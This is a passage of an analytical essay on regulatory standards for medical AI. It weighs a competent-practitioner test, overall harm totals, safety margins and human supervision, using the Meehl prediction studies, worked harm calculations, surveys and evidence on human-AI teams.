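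A regulator could instead decide which general abilities to test by checking whether any competent practitioners lack them. Blind solicitors, for example, show that legal work doesn't require sight when the usual aids are available. It is hard to imagine a competent pharmacist who can't tell that a customer has misunderstood the instructions, so that ability belongs in the test.

Memory is a harder case. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, but pharmacists rely on written records too, and an AI can read the same ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they hide weaknesses and create a brittle appearance of generality. A regulator has less reason than they do to object to a workaround that succeeds in the pharmacy, but it should still test the AI on things that records tend to leave out, such as a worry the patient mentioned on her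 last visit.

Examiners can best test these abilities with the profession's own cases. They could take ordinary prescriptions and add a remark that matters to some, like the one about the car, and a harmless remark to others. Practising pharmacists would work through the same cases for comparison. An AI would lose marks for missing the remarks that matter and for refusing medicine over the harmless ones. This would measure what the AI tends to do as well as what it can do, a distinction that Burnell and colleagues consider important for safety. They also say that tests of mental faculties cannot replace trials in the real workflow, and that researchers still have to establish how each faculty affects practical tasks. Until then, examiners can use faculty scores to help choose cases, but shouldn't use them to decide whether the AI passes.

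Critics could reply that the middle position will end up as broad as the general version, because a customer may mention anything. How broad it becomes depends on the work the AI is allowed to do. An AI that checks doses against hospital records needs to know very little about cars, while one that talks to the public needs a lot of ordinary knowledge. Limiting the information the AI receives makes the test shorter, but it also gives the AI fewer chances to notice a problem. A pharmacist handing over tablets might see that the patient's skin has turned yellow, but a chatbot that renews the prescription by text can't.

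## The view that better results overall are enough

A chatbot that can't see a patient's yellow skin might still pass the overall test, which adds up the harm from all of a system's mistakes, so that good results on common cases can make up for a blind spot. The AI passes if:

Σ nₖ × hₖ × (AI's failure rate on k) ≤ Σ nₖ × hₖ × (practitioner's failure rate on k)

Here nₖ is the number of cases of kind k, hₖ is the harm from one failure, and Σ means adding up over all kinds.

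Suppose the doctors in a region cause 150 serious injuries a year by mistake and an AI would cause 100. Some of the AI's victims would be patients a doctor would have treated correctly. A regulator who refuses the AI to protect those patients accepts 50 more injuries a year. Supporters of the overall test hold the regulator responsible for those injuries, even though nobody can name the people who suffer them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, write that using the less accurate of two methods to decide on parole, admissions or psychiatric care is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical".

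Human professionals have blind spots too, and a whole profession can share one. Grove and Meehl point out that until about 1890 most of what physicians did to patients was useless or harmful. Bleeding and purging were standard procedures, and the doctors who used them had plenty of clinical experience.

### Formulas against clinicians

The evidence for this view predates modern AI. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who came up with the broken-leg example, collected the early studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Each study compared predictions that professionals made by thinking over the facts about a person with predictions that a clerk made by putting those facts into a formula. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the selection was. In all but one, the formula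 did about as well as the professional or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because of a statistical error.

In one of these studies, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students from their school rank and one aptitude test. Counsellors had both of those numbers, plus other test results, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.69 and the clerk's at 0.70. For men, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.45.

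Another study, from 1928, covered 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 facts about each man were favourable or unfavourable to his success, and compared this tally with the judgements of prison psychiatrists. Pollock's notes give figures for two of the psychiatrists. Their predictions of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the tally. Their predictions of failure were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the tally. The psychiatrists could also set aside doubtful cases, while the tally covered everyone.

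Meehl thought it too early to state a general law, because nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis. Grove and Meehl describe a later review of 136 studies on a much wider range of subjects, from medical diagnosis to business failure. Formulas were clearly better in 64 studies, clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of the review, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent. Depending on the analysis, clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 per cent of studies.

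Grove and Meehl had hoped that the eight exceptions would reveal a field where clinicians do better, but the studies had nothing obvious in common. They attributed these results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians usually had. Neither training nor experience made much difference. The formulas succeed partly because they treat the same facts the same way every time. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians, and every formula diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated.

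Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, call the general result the "Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling": on the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts do. This is strong evidence against trusting professional judgement merely because it comes from a professional. It is weaker evidence for handing over a whole role, because someone had already chosen the question and gathered the facts, which in some studies included a clinician's own ratings. A pharmacist has to notice that there is a question. The review also left out some studies in which clinicians could decline to predict but the formula could not. That made the comparison fair, but knowing when to pass a case on is part of a professional's job. Finally, accuracy figures usually count every error equally, which the overall test does not do.

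### Adding harm to the example

In the invented clinic, the AI got 958 of the 1,000 cases right and the practitioner got 891. Suppose a failure does 1 unit of harm in a routine case, 5 in an unusual case, and 100 in an emergency.

| Kind of case | Harm per failure | Practitioner's failures | Practitioner's harm | AI's failures | AI's harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | 90 | 90 | 27 | 27 |
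| Unusual | 5 | 18 | 90 | 9 | 45 |
| Emergency | 100 | 1 | 100 | 6 | 600 |
| All cases | | 109 | 280 | 42 | 672 |

The AI makes fewer than half as many mistakes but does more than twice as much harm, so it fails the overall test as well as the subset test. Its 96 per cent success rate doesn't prove that it is safer, because that figure doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does.

The result depends on how bad an emergency failure is. If it counts as w units of harm, the practitioner's total is 180 + w and the AI's is 72 + 6w. The totals are equal when w is 21.6, so the AI passes if w is lower, and the practitioner does less harm if it is higher. No experiment can settle how many badly treated coughs are as bad as one missed heart attack, so two regulators with the same test results could reach opposite decisions. Regulators should fix the weights before testing, as they should the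 kinds of case.

The mix of cases matters too. If only two emergencies arrive instead of ten, with the weight still at 100 and the other cases unchanged, the AI's expected harm is 192 units and the practitioner's is 200, so the AI passes. With three emergencies, the AI's expected harm is 252 units and the practitioner's is 210, so the AI fails. The same system could be acceptable in a clinic that rarely sees emergencies and dangerous in one that often does, and an epidemic could make emergencies common in a clinic where they had been rare.

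#### Passing emergencies to a person

If someone can recognise all ten emergencies and pass them to the practitioner, the AI causes 72 units of harm and she causes 100. The total of 172 is well below what either would cause alone. A supporter of the overall test should therefore compare ways of dividing the work between people and machines, as well as replacing one with the other.

The gain depends on how many emergencies the hand-over catches. To match the practitioner working alone, the combination needs a hand-over that catches at least 78 per cent of emergencies if the AI handles 40 per cent of the missed ones correctly, or 88 per cent if the AI fails in all of them.

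False alarms do much less damage. Sending 100 routine cases to the practitioner by mistake adds about 7 units of harm, because she fails in 10 per cent of them and the AI fails in 3 per cent. It therefore makes sense for the AI to hand over cases when in doubt, as long as the practitioner still has time for the real emergencies.

### When to accept a more accurate system's answer

When the AI gives an answer, a professional may have to decide whether to accept it over her own. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that she should let it replace her own reasons entirely, which he calls AI preemptionism. The argument is that if a source is reliably more accurate than you, you will be right most often by adopting its answer outright, because mixing in your own opinion will only make you less accurate. One of the studies in Meehl's book gives this some support. Counsellors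 who knew a formula's prediction of a student's grades tended to predict the grades less accurately than the formula alone, although the result was of borderline statistical significance.

Lange, a philosopher in Munich, rejects complete replacement. An AI with an excellent record can seem infallible even when it lacks a fact that the user has. It also doesn't hesitate or show doubt. And if it gives no reasons, a doctor who adopts its diagnosis gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. Lange would have her treat the answer as weighty evidence alongside what she already knows. She should defer by default, but hold back or reconsider if:

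- the question lies outside the AI's validated field;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- she has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The man who keeps his insulin in a hot car falls under the last condition. But Grove and Meehl argue that professionals' overrides usually fail. When a clinician and a formula agree on a yes-or-no prediction, they are right equally often. Clinicians would therefore be more accurate overall if they were usually right when they overrode the formula, and studies show that they are not. Grove and Meehl concede that a few well-founded overrides could be hidden among many careless ones, and they knew of no study that had separated the two. They suggest overriding only when the reason is very clear. It is very clear in the insulin case, because a pharmacist can ask where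 the man keeps his insulin and nobody disputes that heat damages it.

Lange's first or second condition would cover a known blind spot, but an undiscovered one might trigger none of his conditions, and the user would go on deferring in the cases where the AI does worst. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for default deference, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to tell when something has gone wrong. He says some narrow medical imaging systems come close.

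Accuracy may also be the wrong thing to measure. Lange (2026) argues that full deference to a chatbot defeats the purpose of psychotherapy, which is to develop a patient's self-knowledge and critical reflection. *Experts or Authorities?* questions whether an AI alone can be an authority, and gives that status to a person together with an AI they have learned to use well. On this view, a regulator would have to test the person and the AI together.

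### A patient with no doctor nearby

A hand-over needs a person to receive the case, and many patients can't reach one. "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody," writes Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, in *The Best Available Human Standard*, a 2023 essay on One Useful Thing. For such situations, the essay proposes asking whether the best AI available at a particular time and place would do better than the best human who could actually help.

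Mollick's main examples are an adviser for a new business and a coach for a team. In both, a person still makes the decisions, so experiments are fairly safe. He did not think that the AI systems of 2023 could provide health care well or safely, and he called for careful study before anyone deployed them. Today's systems are far more capable, but they still need that comparison for each task. In *Superhuman?*, a 2024 post on One Useful Thing, he noted that GPT-4 could make a good diagnosis and then get the arithmetic of the prescription wrong.

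Suppose a woman who lives four hours by road from the nearest clinic is running out of blood pressure tablets, and without help she will stop taking them. An AI that renews her prescription correctly 97 per cent of the time is much better than nothing, and it would be perverse to refuse it to her because a doctor she can't see would handle emergencies better.

Now suppose that she has chest pain. The AI in the example handles 40 per cent of emergencies correctly. Without it, even with no doctor nearby, she might ring a relative who is a nurse, find a doctor by video or set out for the hospital. If people in her position get proper help in half of all emergencies without the AI, and its advice replaces their own judgement, the AI makes things worse. A wrong answer that reassures her could be more dangerous than no answer. The fair comparison is with what patients do without an AI, and a regulator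 would have to find that out before using their isolation as a reason to approve one.

The standard also makes permission depend on time and place, so if a clinic opened in her village, the system would have to perform better to be permitted there. A regulator could handle this by permitting the system only for patients who have no timely alternative, and reviewing the permission when services change. Mollick's comparison also takes the shortage of doctors as given, which creates a political risk, because a government that can point to an approved AI has less reason to end the shortage.

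### Who bears the new errors

Total harm can fall while one group fares worse. Suppose each emergency failure causes only 15 units of harm. The AI now passes the overall test, with 162 units of harm against the practitioner's 195. But the harm to the ten emergency patients rises from 15 units to 90, and the improvement goes entirely to other people.

The parole study raises the same problem. The men whom the psychiatrists wrongly expected to fail had much to gain from a switch to Burgess's tally. The public might have lost something, because 24 per cent of the men for whom the tally predicted success went on to fail, compared with 15 and 20 per cent for the two psychiatrists. One of the 21 facts in the tally was the nationality of a man's father, which could count for or against him whatever he had done. If he complained that this was unfair, pointing to the tally's better overall score would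 not answer him.

Supporters of the overall test can reply that refusing the AI also harms some patients. Keeping the practitioner makes emergency patients safer, but it harms patients whom the AI would have treated correctly, and they matter just as much. Besides, most people don't know which kind of patient they will be. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 cases would choose the AI, because it lowers her expected harm.

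This is a good reply when the risk is spread evenly, but some people know that theirs is higher. For a man with heart disease, one visit in 50 might be an emergency instead of one in 100, with the usual mix among his other visits. If an emergency failure counts as 15 units of harm, he should expect about 20 per cent more harm from the AI than from the practitioner, so he has good reason to reject an arrangement that suits the average patient.

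The clinic could let him see the practitioner every time, and a parole board could stop using the father's nationality and measure how much accuracy it lost. Such remedies keep most of the gain, but someone has to know which group does worse. A regulator who applies the overall test should therefore ask for results by group as well as the total. If the clinic can't tell in advance who will have an emergency, the regulator has to decide whether to allow the AI at all. Refusing it would spare the ten emergency patients 75 units of harm but add 108 units of harm for the other 990.

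## The view that an AI must be clearly better than practitioners

If doctors in a region cause 150 serious injuries a year and an AI would cause 149, the AI passes the overall test. Supporters of the margin test think such a narrow win is too little to justify the switch. They would admit the AI only if:

AI's total harm ≤ (1 − m) × practitioner's total harm

Both totals weight failures by how common and how harmful they are, and m is the margin. With a margin of 20 per cent, the AI could cause no more than 120 injuries. With a margin of zero, the margin test is the same as the overall test.

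### What people ask for

Most survey respondents want AI to outperform practitioners by some margin, though they differ on its size. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports on a questionnaire mailed in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. It covered three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting a heart attack on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Respondents saw the current human performance on each task and stated how many cases an AI could acceptably miss or refer needlessly. Forty-five per cent of the physicians and 31 per cent of the other adults replied.

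Both groups wanted the AI to outperform the human on every task. For chest pain, the human was a nurse deciding whom to refer.

| Chest pain | Nurse | Physicians want from AI | Public wants from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Needless referrals, out of 100 patients who didn't need one | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The physicians' answers would cut missed emergencies from 16 to 5 (69 per cent), but needless referrals only from 66 to 50 (24 per cent). The public would accept no missed emergencies, a standard that no finite test could confirm. A developer could also meet that demand with a useless AI. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Rasmus Arvidsson, a specialist in general practice, says a developer could "just make it say that everyone is sick".

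People who work alongside AI also accept fewer errors from it than from people. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, polled 44 staff of a Copenhagen radiology department about reading knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3 per cent of cases from people and 6.8 per cent from an AI. Earlier research had found error rates of 10 to 14 per cent for people and 13 per cent for the department's own AI, so both exceeded the limit the staff set for AI. The poll was small and informal, and the department held it after the AI had misclassified its first patient.

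The British government commissioned six workshops on automated vehicles with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most participants rejected the average driver as too low a standard, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They preferred "careful and competent", the phrase in British law, which 38 per cent called a reasonable benchmark before the workshops and 73 per cent did afterwards. But the organisers had shown them a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one, and participants came to favour the phrase only once they understood it that way. Without that guidance, some thought it described half of all drivers, and others wanted it to mean the top 5 per cent. A legal standard that sounds like parity with a competent human can therefore require an AI to be much better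 than the average practitioner or no better, depending on how people interpret it.

Suraci reports a larger survey in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*. In a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK, 37 per cent said they would use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, 57 per cent would use a slightly safer one, and about 75 per cent would use a much safer one. Only 4 per cent would use one that was slightly less safe. The survey measured what people would ride in, and what a regulator should permit is a separate question.

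### Reasons that do not rest on opinion

A regulator might want a margin even if the public didn't, because test results tend to overstate how well AI systems perform. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* pooled published studies of systems that detect heart attacks and found a score of 0.97. The score is the chance that a system ranks a random patient who is having a heart attack above a random patient who isn't, so guessing would score 0.5. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested one such system on two large groups of European emergency patients, and it scored 0.79 and 0.84, below the physicians' overall judgement. The pooled studies covered other systems, so some of the difference may come from the systems rather than the tests.

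The gap is wider for chatbots. *AI medical chatbots* (Salisbury, 2026) contrasts a score above 95 per cent on the US medical licensing examination with a trial in which chatbots talking to real people reached the right diagnosis in only 35 per cent of cases. The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. According to BJGP Life, participants who used the chatbots chose the right level of care, such as a family doctor or an ambulance, no more often than people who used their usual sources. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* points out that tests with simulated patients had not predicted this.

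A margin is a crude correction for such gaps because nobody knows beforehand whether 20 per cent is too much or far too little. A trial in the real setting would measure the gap, and once a regulator has that measurement, this reason for a margin mostly disappears.

Unsettled liability is a weaker reason to require that an AI be better by a clear margin. Physicians Practice (2026) describes courts as only starting to ask whether a doctor is negligent for using an AI improperly, or for not using one that would have caught a missed diagnosis. Until that is settled, an injured patient may struggle to establish who must pay, and a regulator might want fewer injuries to make up for it. But a margin doesn't compensate the patients who are still injured, and compulsory insurance would help them more.

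### When one system makes everyone's mistakes

The third reason would remain even if tests were perfect and the law were clear. Suppose 1,000 patients with the same condition each see a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1 per cent chance of erring. The expected number of errors is 10, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 3. The chance of more than 30 errors is below one in a million.

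Now suppose one AI treats all 1,000, with a 1 per cent chance that it mishandles the condition in all of them. The expected number of errors is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 100.

Most real cases lie in between. With n patients, an error probability p and a correlation ρ (rho) between any two patients' errors:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

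The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent doctors) | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (one shared flaw) | 10 | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors triples the spread. Doctors' errors aren't fully independent either, since doctors read the same textbooks, and the physicians who bled their patients all made the same mistake. But copies of one system have far more in common. Lenskjold and colleagues note that a medical AI whose software is locked gives the same answer for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one.

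How errors are distributed can matter even to someone who cares only about expected harm. A thousand patients mistreated at once can overwhelm the hospitals that have to treat them, so the harm grows faster than the number of errors. A patient whom one doctor fails can also go to another, but asking the same AI again only repeats the first opinion.

Shared errors also have the advantage that a single repair fixes them for everyone. If the clinic notices the flaw after 100 patients and corrects it, the expected number of errors falls from 10 to 1, which is fewer than the doctors make. If nobody notices, the flaw persists for the next thousand patients.

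Requiring the AI to be better by a margin does little to reduce the spread in the number of errors. Halving the AI's chance of having the flaw halves the expected errors to 5, but the standard deviation only falls from 100 to about 70. Reducing it to the doctors' 3 would require a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Dividing the patients among ten different systems would reduce it to about 32 without any improvement in accuracy, provided that the systems don't share a weakness. Correlated errors are a strong reason for caution, but they are a better reason to use varied systems, introduce them gradually and detect problems quickly than to require a margin.

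### Whether stricter treatment is a double standard

Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, objects that primary care has diagnostic error rates of 10 to 15 per cent and that some people die because care is delayed. If the possibility of error disqualifies AI, it should disqualify the existing system too. That argument defeats the demand for an AI that never misses an emergency. It has less force against a demand that AI beat practitioners by a 20 per cent margin, which would still allow it many errors.

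Some of the public's strictness does look like prejudice. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes experiments in which one AI's immoral act changed people's moral view of AIs in general more than one person's immoral act changed their view of humans. It is sensible to judge a system by what another copy of it did, since the copies share their flaws, but not to judge unrelated systems that way.

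Philosophers have debated the double standard mainly in connection with transparency. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves. For example, a doctor may decide on a hunch and construct her stated reasons afterward.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that we choose how an algorithm works but not how a brain works, so we bear more responsibility for what the algorithm does. They give the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose stability software relied heavily on one sensor. The sensor failed on a Lion Air flight, the software pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. A safer design was available. Their argument justifies requiring developers to remove avoidable flaws,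 but a regulator who keeps an AI out also makes a choice, and bears some responsibility for the patients the AI would have helped.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, denies that there is a double standard. Human thinking is opaque, but it is stable, reasonably safe and much the same from person to person, while AI systems change quickly and differ widely. If a new kind of human changed as fast and was as unpredictable, we shouldn't entrust decisions to them either. The same rule applies to everyone, and AI fares worse under it because of facts that could change, so a system with a long, stable record would be judged less strictly.

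Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing AI with experts instead of ordinary people. Patients can't follow a specialist's reasoning either, yet they reasonably rely on it when they have other grounds for trust. Some of the British workshop participants expected to want much less proof after automated vehicles arrived than before. One compared the vehicles with aeroplanes, which people trust because of their history. On this reasoning, the required margin over practitioners should shrink as evidence accumulates.

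In *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) move the debate to accuracy and argue that it is sometimes acceptable for an AI to be less accurate than the people it replaces. One reason is cost, since a cheaper system frees money for other patients. The other is speed. In their invented example, clinicians diagnose 90 of 100 hospital patients correctly and an AI only 80. The clinicians miss 5 cases of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and the AI misses 10. But the clinicians take longer, and 10 of the patients they diagnose correctly die anyway. In total, 15 patients die under the clinicians and at most 10 under the AI.

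The example undermines the demand that an AI be more accurate by some margin, but the AI would pass if the margin were measured in deaths, because it cuts them by a third. The argument from cost is harder to accommodate, because the patients who gain may not be the ones who lose. A hospital might miss slightly more stomach cancers and spend the savings on better care for a much larger number of broken ankles. Mainz and colleagues note that utilitarians should accept this trade if it does more good in total, while many other philosophers would reject it. They don't take a side, but they say their argument still applies when the savings go to patients with more serious diseases.

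### The harm done while waiting

Requiring a margin allows avoidable harm whenever the AI is already better than practitioners. In the region where doctors cause 150 serious injuries a year, an AI might cause 10 per cent fewer today, and its developers might reduce its remaining harm by a tenth each year. A regulator who insisted on a 30 per cent margin would have to wait three years. The AI would have prevented 15, 28 and 41 injuries in those years, about 84 in all.

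People who want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers by a wide margin may not realise how many casualties the wait could allow. Suraci found that 92 per cent of respondents underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The average guess was 11,402 and the official figure was 29,711. If automated vehicles did a tenth of the driving and had 10 per cent fewer such casualties than human drivers, each year of delay would mean about 300 more people killed or seriously injured. Someone who believed the average guess would estimate 114.

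Requiring a fixed high score can do more harm than requiring a margin over practitioners. *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* tested an AI on the ECGs of 24,511 Swedish patients with chest pain, of whom 467 had a blocked artery causing a heart attack. The AI detected 52 per cent of those heart attacks and the standard ECG criteria detected 23 per cent, a difference of about 135 patients, and the AI raised no more false alarms. A hospital that required a 95 per cent detection rate would reject the AI and keep criteria that miss three-quarters of these attacks, though its doctors would also have blood tests and their own judgement.

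These calculations all assume that the AI's advantage is real. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the tests were wrong and that the AI that seemed 10 per cent safer is actually 30 per cent more harmful. Allowing its use would then raise expected harm by 2 per cent, and waiting would be right. The case for requiring a margin is strongest when the evidence is weak, though a small supervised trial may resolve the doubt sooner than waiting for a better system.

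### A margin on the average and the blind spot

Requiring a large overall margin leaves an AI less room for serious failures, but it does not rule out blind spots. In the invented clinic, with an emergency failure counted as 15 units of harm, the AI caused 162 units and the practitioner 195, a margin of 17 per cent. If the regulator asks for 50 per cent, the developer can meet the requirement by eliminating every error in routine and unusual cases, without improving how the AI handles emergencies. The AI then causes 90 units of harm, a margin of 54 per cent, and still mishandles six emergencies in ten.

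Requiring a margin above 54 per cent would force the AI to improve in emergencies, but only because the clinic sees ten of them. If it saw two, the same AI, perfect elsewhere but failing in 60 per cent of emergencies, would pass even if the required margin were 90 per cent. A margin on the total gives less protection against a weakness when the cases it affects are rarer.

The Swedish respondents avoided part of this problem because they set limits for particular tasks and separated missed emergencies from needless referrals. But a system can still have a weak point within a single task. In the European validation study, the heart attack system, at its setting for ruling out an attack, caught about 97.5 per cent of cases, more than the Swedish physicians asked for in sorting chest pain. Most of the patients it missed had the same kind of heart attack, in which the heart needs more oxygen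 than its blood supply delivers. Doctors also find that kind hard to recognise, so the weakness may not be particular to the system, but the overall rate alone would not have shown that the missed cases were mostly of one kind.

A regulator could require a margin on every kind of case. The practitioner fails in 10 per cent of emergencies, so with a 20 per cent margin the AI could fail in no more than 8 per cent. This would exclude the AI in the example, but it is stricter than the competent-practitioner view and very hard to verify. To have a good chance of telling 8 per cent from 10, the regulator would need results from roughly 2,500 emergencies for the AI and as many for practitioners, whereas a couple of dozen would be enough to tell 60 per cent from 10. A more practical rule would require a margin on the total and check each kind of case only for large shortfalls, which a regulator can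 do with little testing once someone has thought of the right kinds to test.

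## The view that a professional must stay responsible, and how well supervision works

Nobody can test an AI on kinds of case that nobody has thought of. One remedy is to leave a professional in charge who can step in when such a case arises. Supporters of the responsible-professional view want that protection, but they would keep a professional in charge even if the AI had never failed a test. They argue that, besides a good chance of a correct answer, a patient needs someone who can explain the decision, has asked what the patient wants, and will be held accountable if the decision was careless.

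### Why a perfect score might not be enough

Suppose a violinist with cancer has to choose between two drugs. One gives her a slightly better chance of survival but may leave her fingers numb. There is no answer key for this choice, because the right drug depends on how much playing matters to her. A good doctor finds this out, explains what each drug would mean for her and makes a recommendation. If the doctor does this carelessly, the violinist can complain to a licensing board, which can end the doctor's career.

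An AI might learn to do much of this. It could ask about the violin to learn what the patient values, and explain the risks clearly, perhaps better than a hurried doctor would. But it has no licence or livelihood to lose, so the demand for someone who can face sanctions remains however much the technology improves.

The main American medical bodies want doctors to stay responsible when AI is used. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), from the American Medical Association (AMA), sets out five lasting responsibilities for doctors, including exercising clinical judgement and overseeing the use of technology. The AMA expects doctors to balance competing risks against each patient's preferences and goals, and to provide accountability "that technology alone cannot". In June its delegates voted that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.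 The AMA also opposes letting AI replace a doctor's review when an insurer decides what to cover. Its framework does not specify how closely a doctor must check each decision.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) takes a similar position but allows an exception. ACP (2024) recommended limiting AI to a supportive role in clinical decisions. In August 2026 ACP (2026) announced an ethics paper that gives further reasons. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the paper argues that an AI can't be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time or form a therapeutic bond with them. However, epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that ACP would accept autonomous AI in rare cases, for simple decisions with little risk, as long as a clinician can always step in. Somebody has to judge which decisions are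 safe enough, and the AI's results would surely be part of the evidence. ACP's position is therefore less absolute than the view that no score is ever sufficient.

Both bodies represent people whose work is at stake, but their argument doesn't depend on doctors being more accurate than machines. *Irreplaceable* (Lin, 2026), a president's column in a family medicine journal, defends the doctor's role while conceding that "in many technical aspects, the machines will win".

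#### Whether the responsible person must check each case

People can be responsible for work without checking every piece of it. A doctor who orders a blood test doesn't repeat it herself, and if the laboratory has calibrated its machine badly, the laboratory is responsible for the error. Nickel (2022) makes a similar argument about AI in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*. He describes a clinician who used to decide from her own observations whether a frail patient should have a treatment, and who now relies largely on a colour-coded risk score. She has handed over some of her discretion to the system. The system can't bear a moral obligation, so the people who built and deployed it owe it to her to ensure that the system works properly.

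Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita (2024), in *Annals On Call*, set out ACP's policy in full, including a recommendation that developers also be accountable for how their models perform. The person who answers for an AI could therefore be a company director, or a hospital's medical director with the power to switch the system off. The argument that a doctor must review each decision also depends on the practical claim that her review catches the AI's mistakes.

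Reviewing doctors may not be in a good position to do that. *Clinician in the loop*, a critical article in the BMJ (Toro-Tobon, 2026), gives the example of a specialist who scans a patient's thyroid and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay if the AI turns out to be right. Accepting is easier for her even when her own judgement is correct. US, European and World Health Organization guidance recommends this kind of review, but Toro-Tobon argues that it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. A hospital could make overriding the AI less risky for doctors by protecting those who record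 a sound reason, but that wouldn't give them more time or help them recognise a mistake.

### The errors a supervisor corrects and the errors she adds

A supervisor corrects some of an AI's errors, but she also replaces some of its correct answers with wrong ones. After her review:

errors left = (1 − c) × AI's errors + o × AI's correct answers

Here c is the share of the AI's errors that she corrects, and o is the share of its correct answers that she spoils.

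In the invented clinic, the AI made 42 errors in 1,000 cases. If the practitioner reviews every answer, corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 3 per cent of the correct answers, 21 of the AI's errors remain and she adds 29 of her own, so the total rises from 42 to 50. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change wrongly.

She can still reduce harm while adding errors. If an emergency failure does 100 units of harm, as in the original example, correcting half of the errors of each kind cuts the harm from 672 units to 386. If she instead corrects every routine and unusual error but misses all six emergencies, only 35 errors are left, but they do 650 units of harm. In both cases, the practitioner working alone would have done less harm, at 280 units. A supervisor's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether she covers the AI's blind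 spot.

Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors warned in a JAMA essay that keeping doctors in the loop may worsen results once an AI is consistently better than doctors, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They stress the errors that doctors add, and one reason they give is that people tend to override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this tendency, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Toro-Tobon worries that doctors will accept too many of an AI's answers, while Emanuel worries that they will reject too many, but both problems arise when a supervisor can't tell which answers are wrong.

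#### Evidence on teams of people and AI

The essay's main evidence about human-AI teams is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved the results when the people were better than the AI, but made them worse than the AI's own when the AI was better. Those experiments involved older systems, but a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

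Much of the newer evidence in the essay compares an AI with doctors who work without it. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9 per cent of 302 of those cases. In a trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under doctors' usual care. These results are good evidence of what AI can do, but they don't show how many of its errors a supervisor would catch.

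Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations. They also cite a few recent studies in which doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features, where a regulator would most want a supervisor. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

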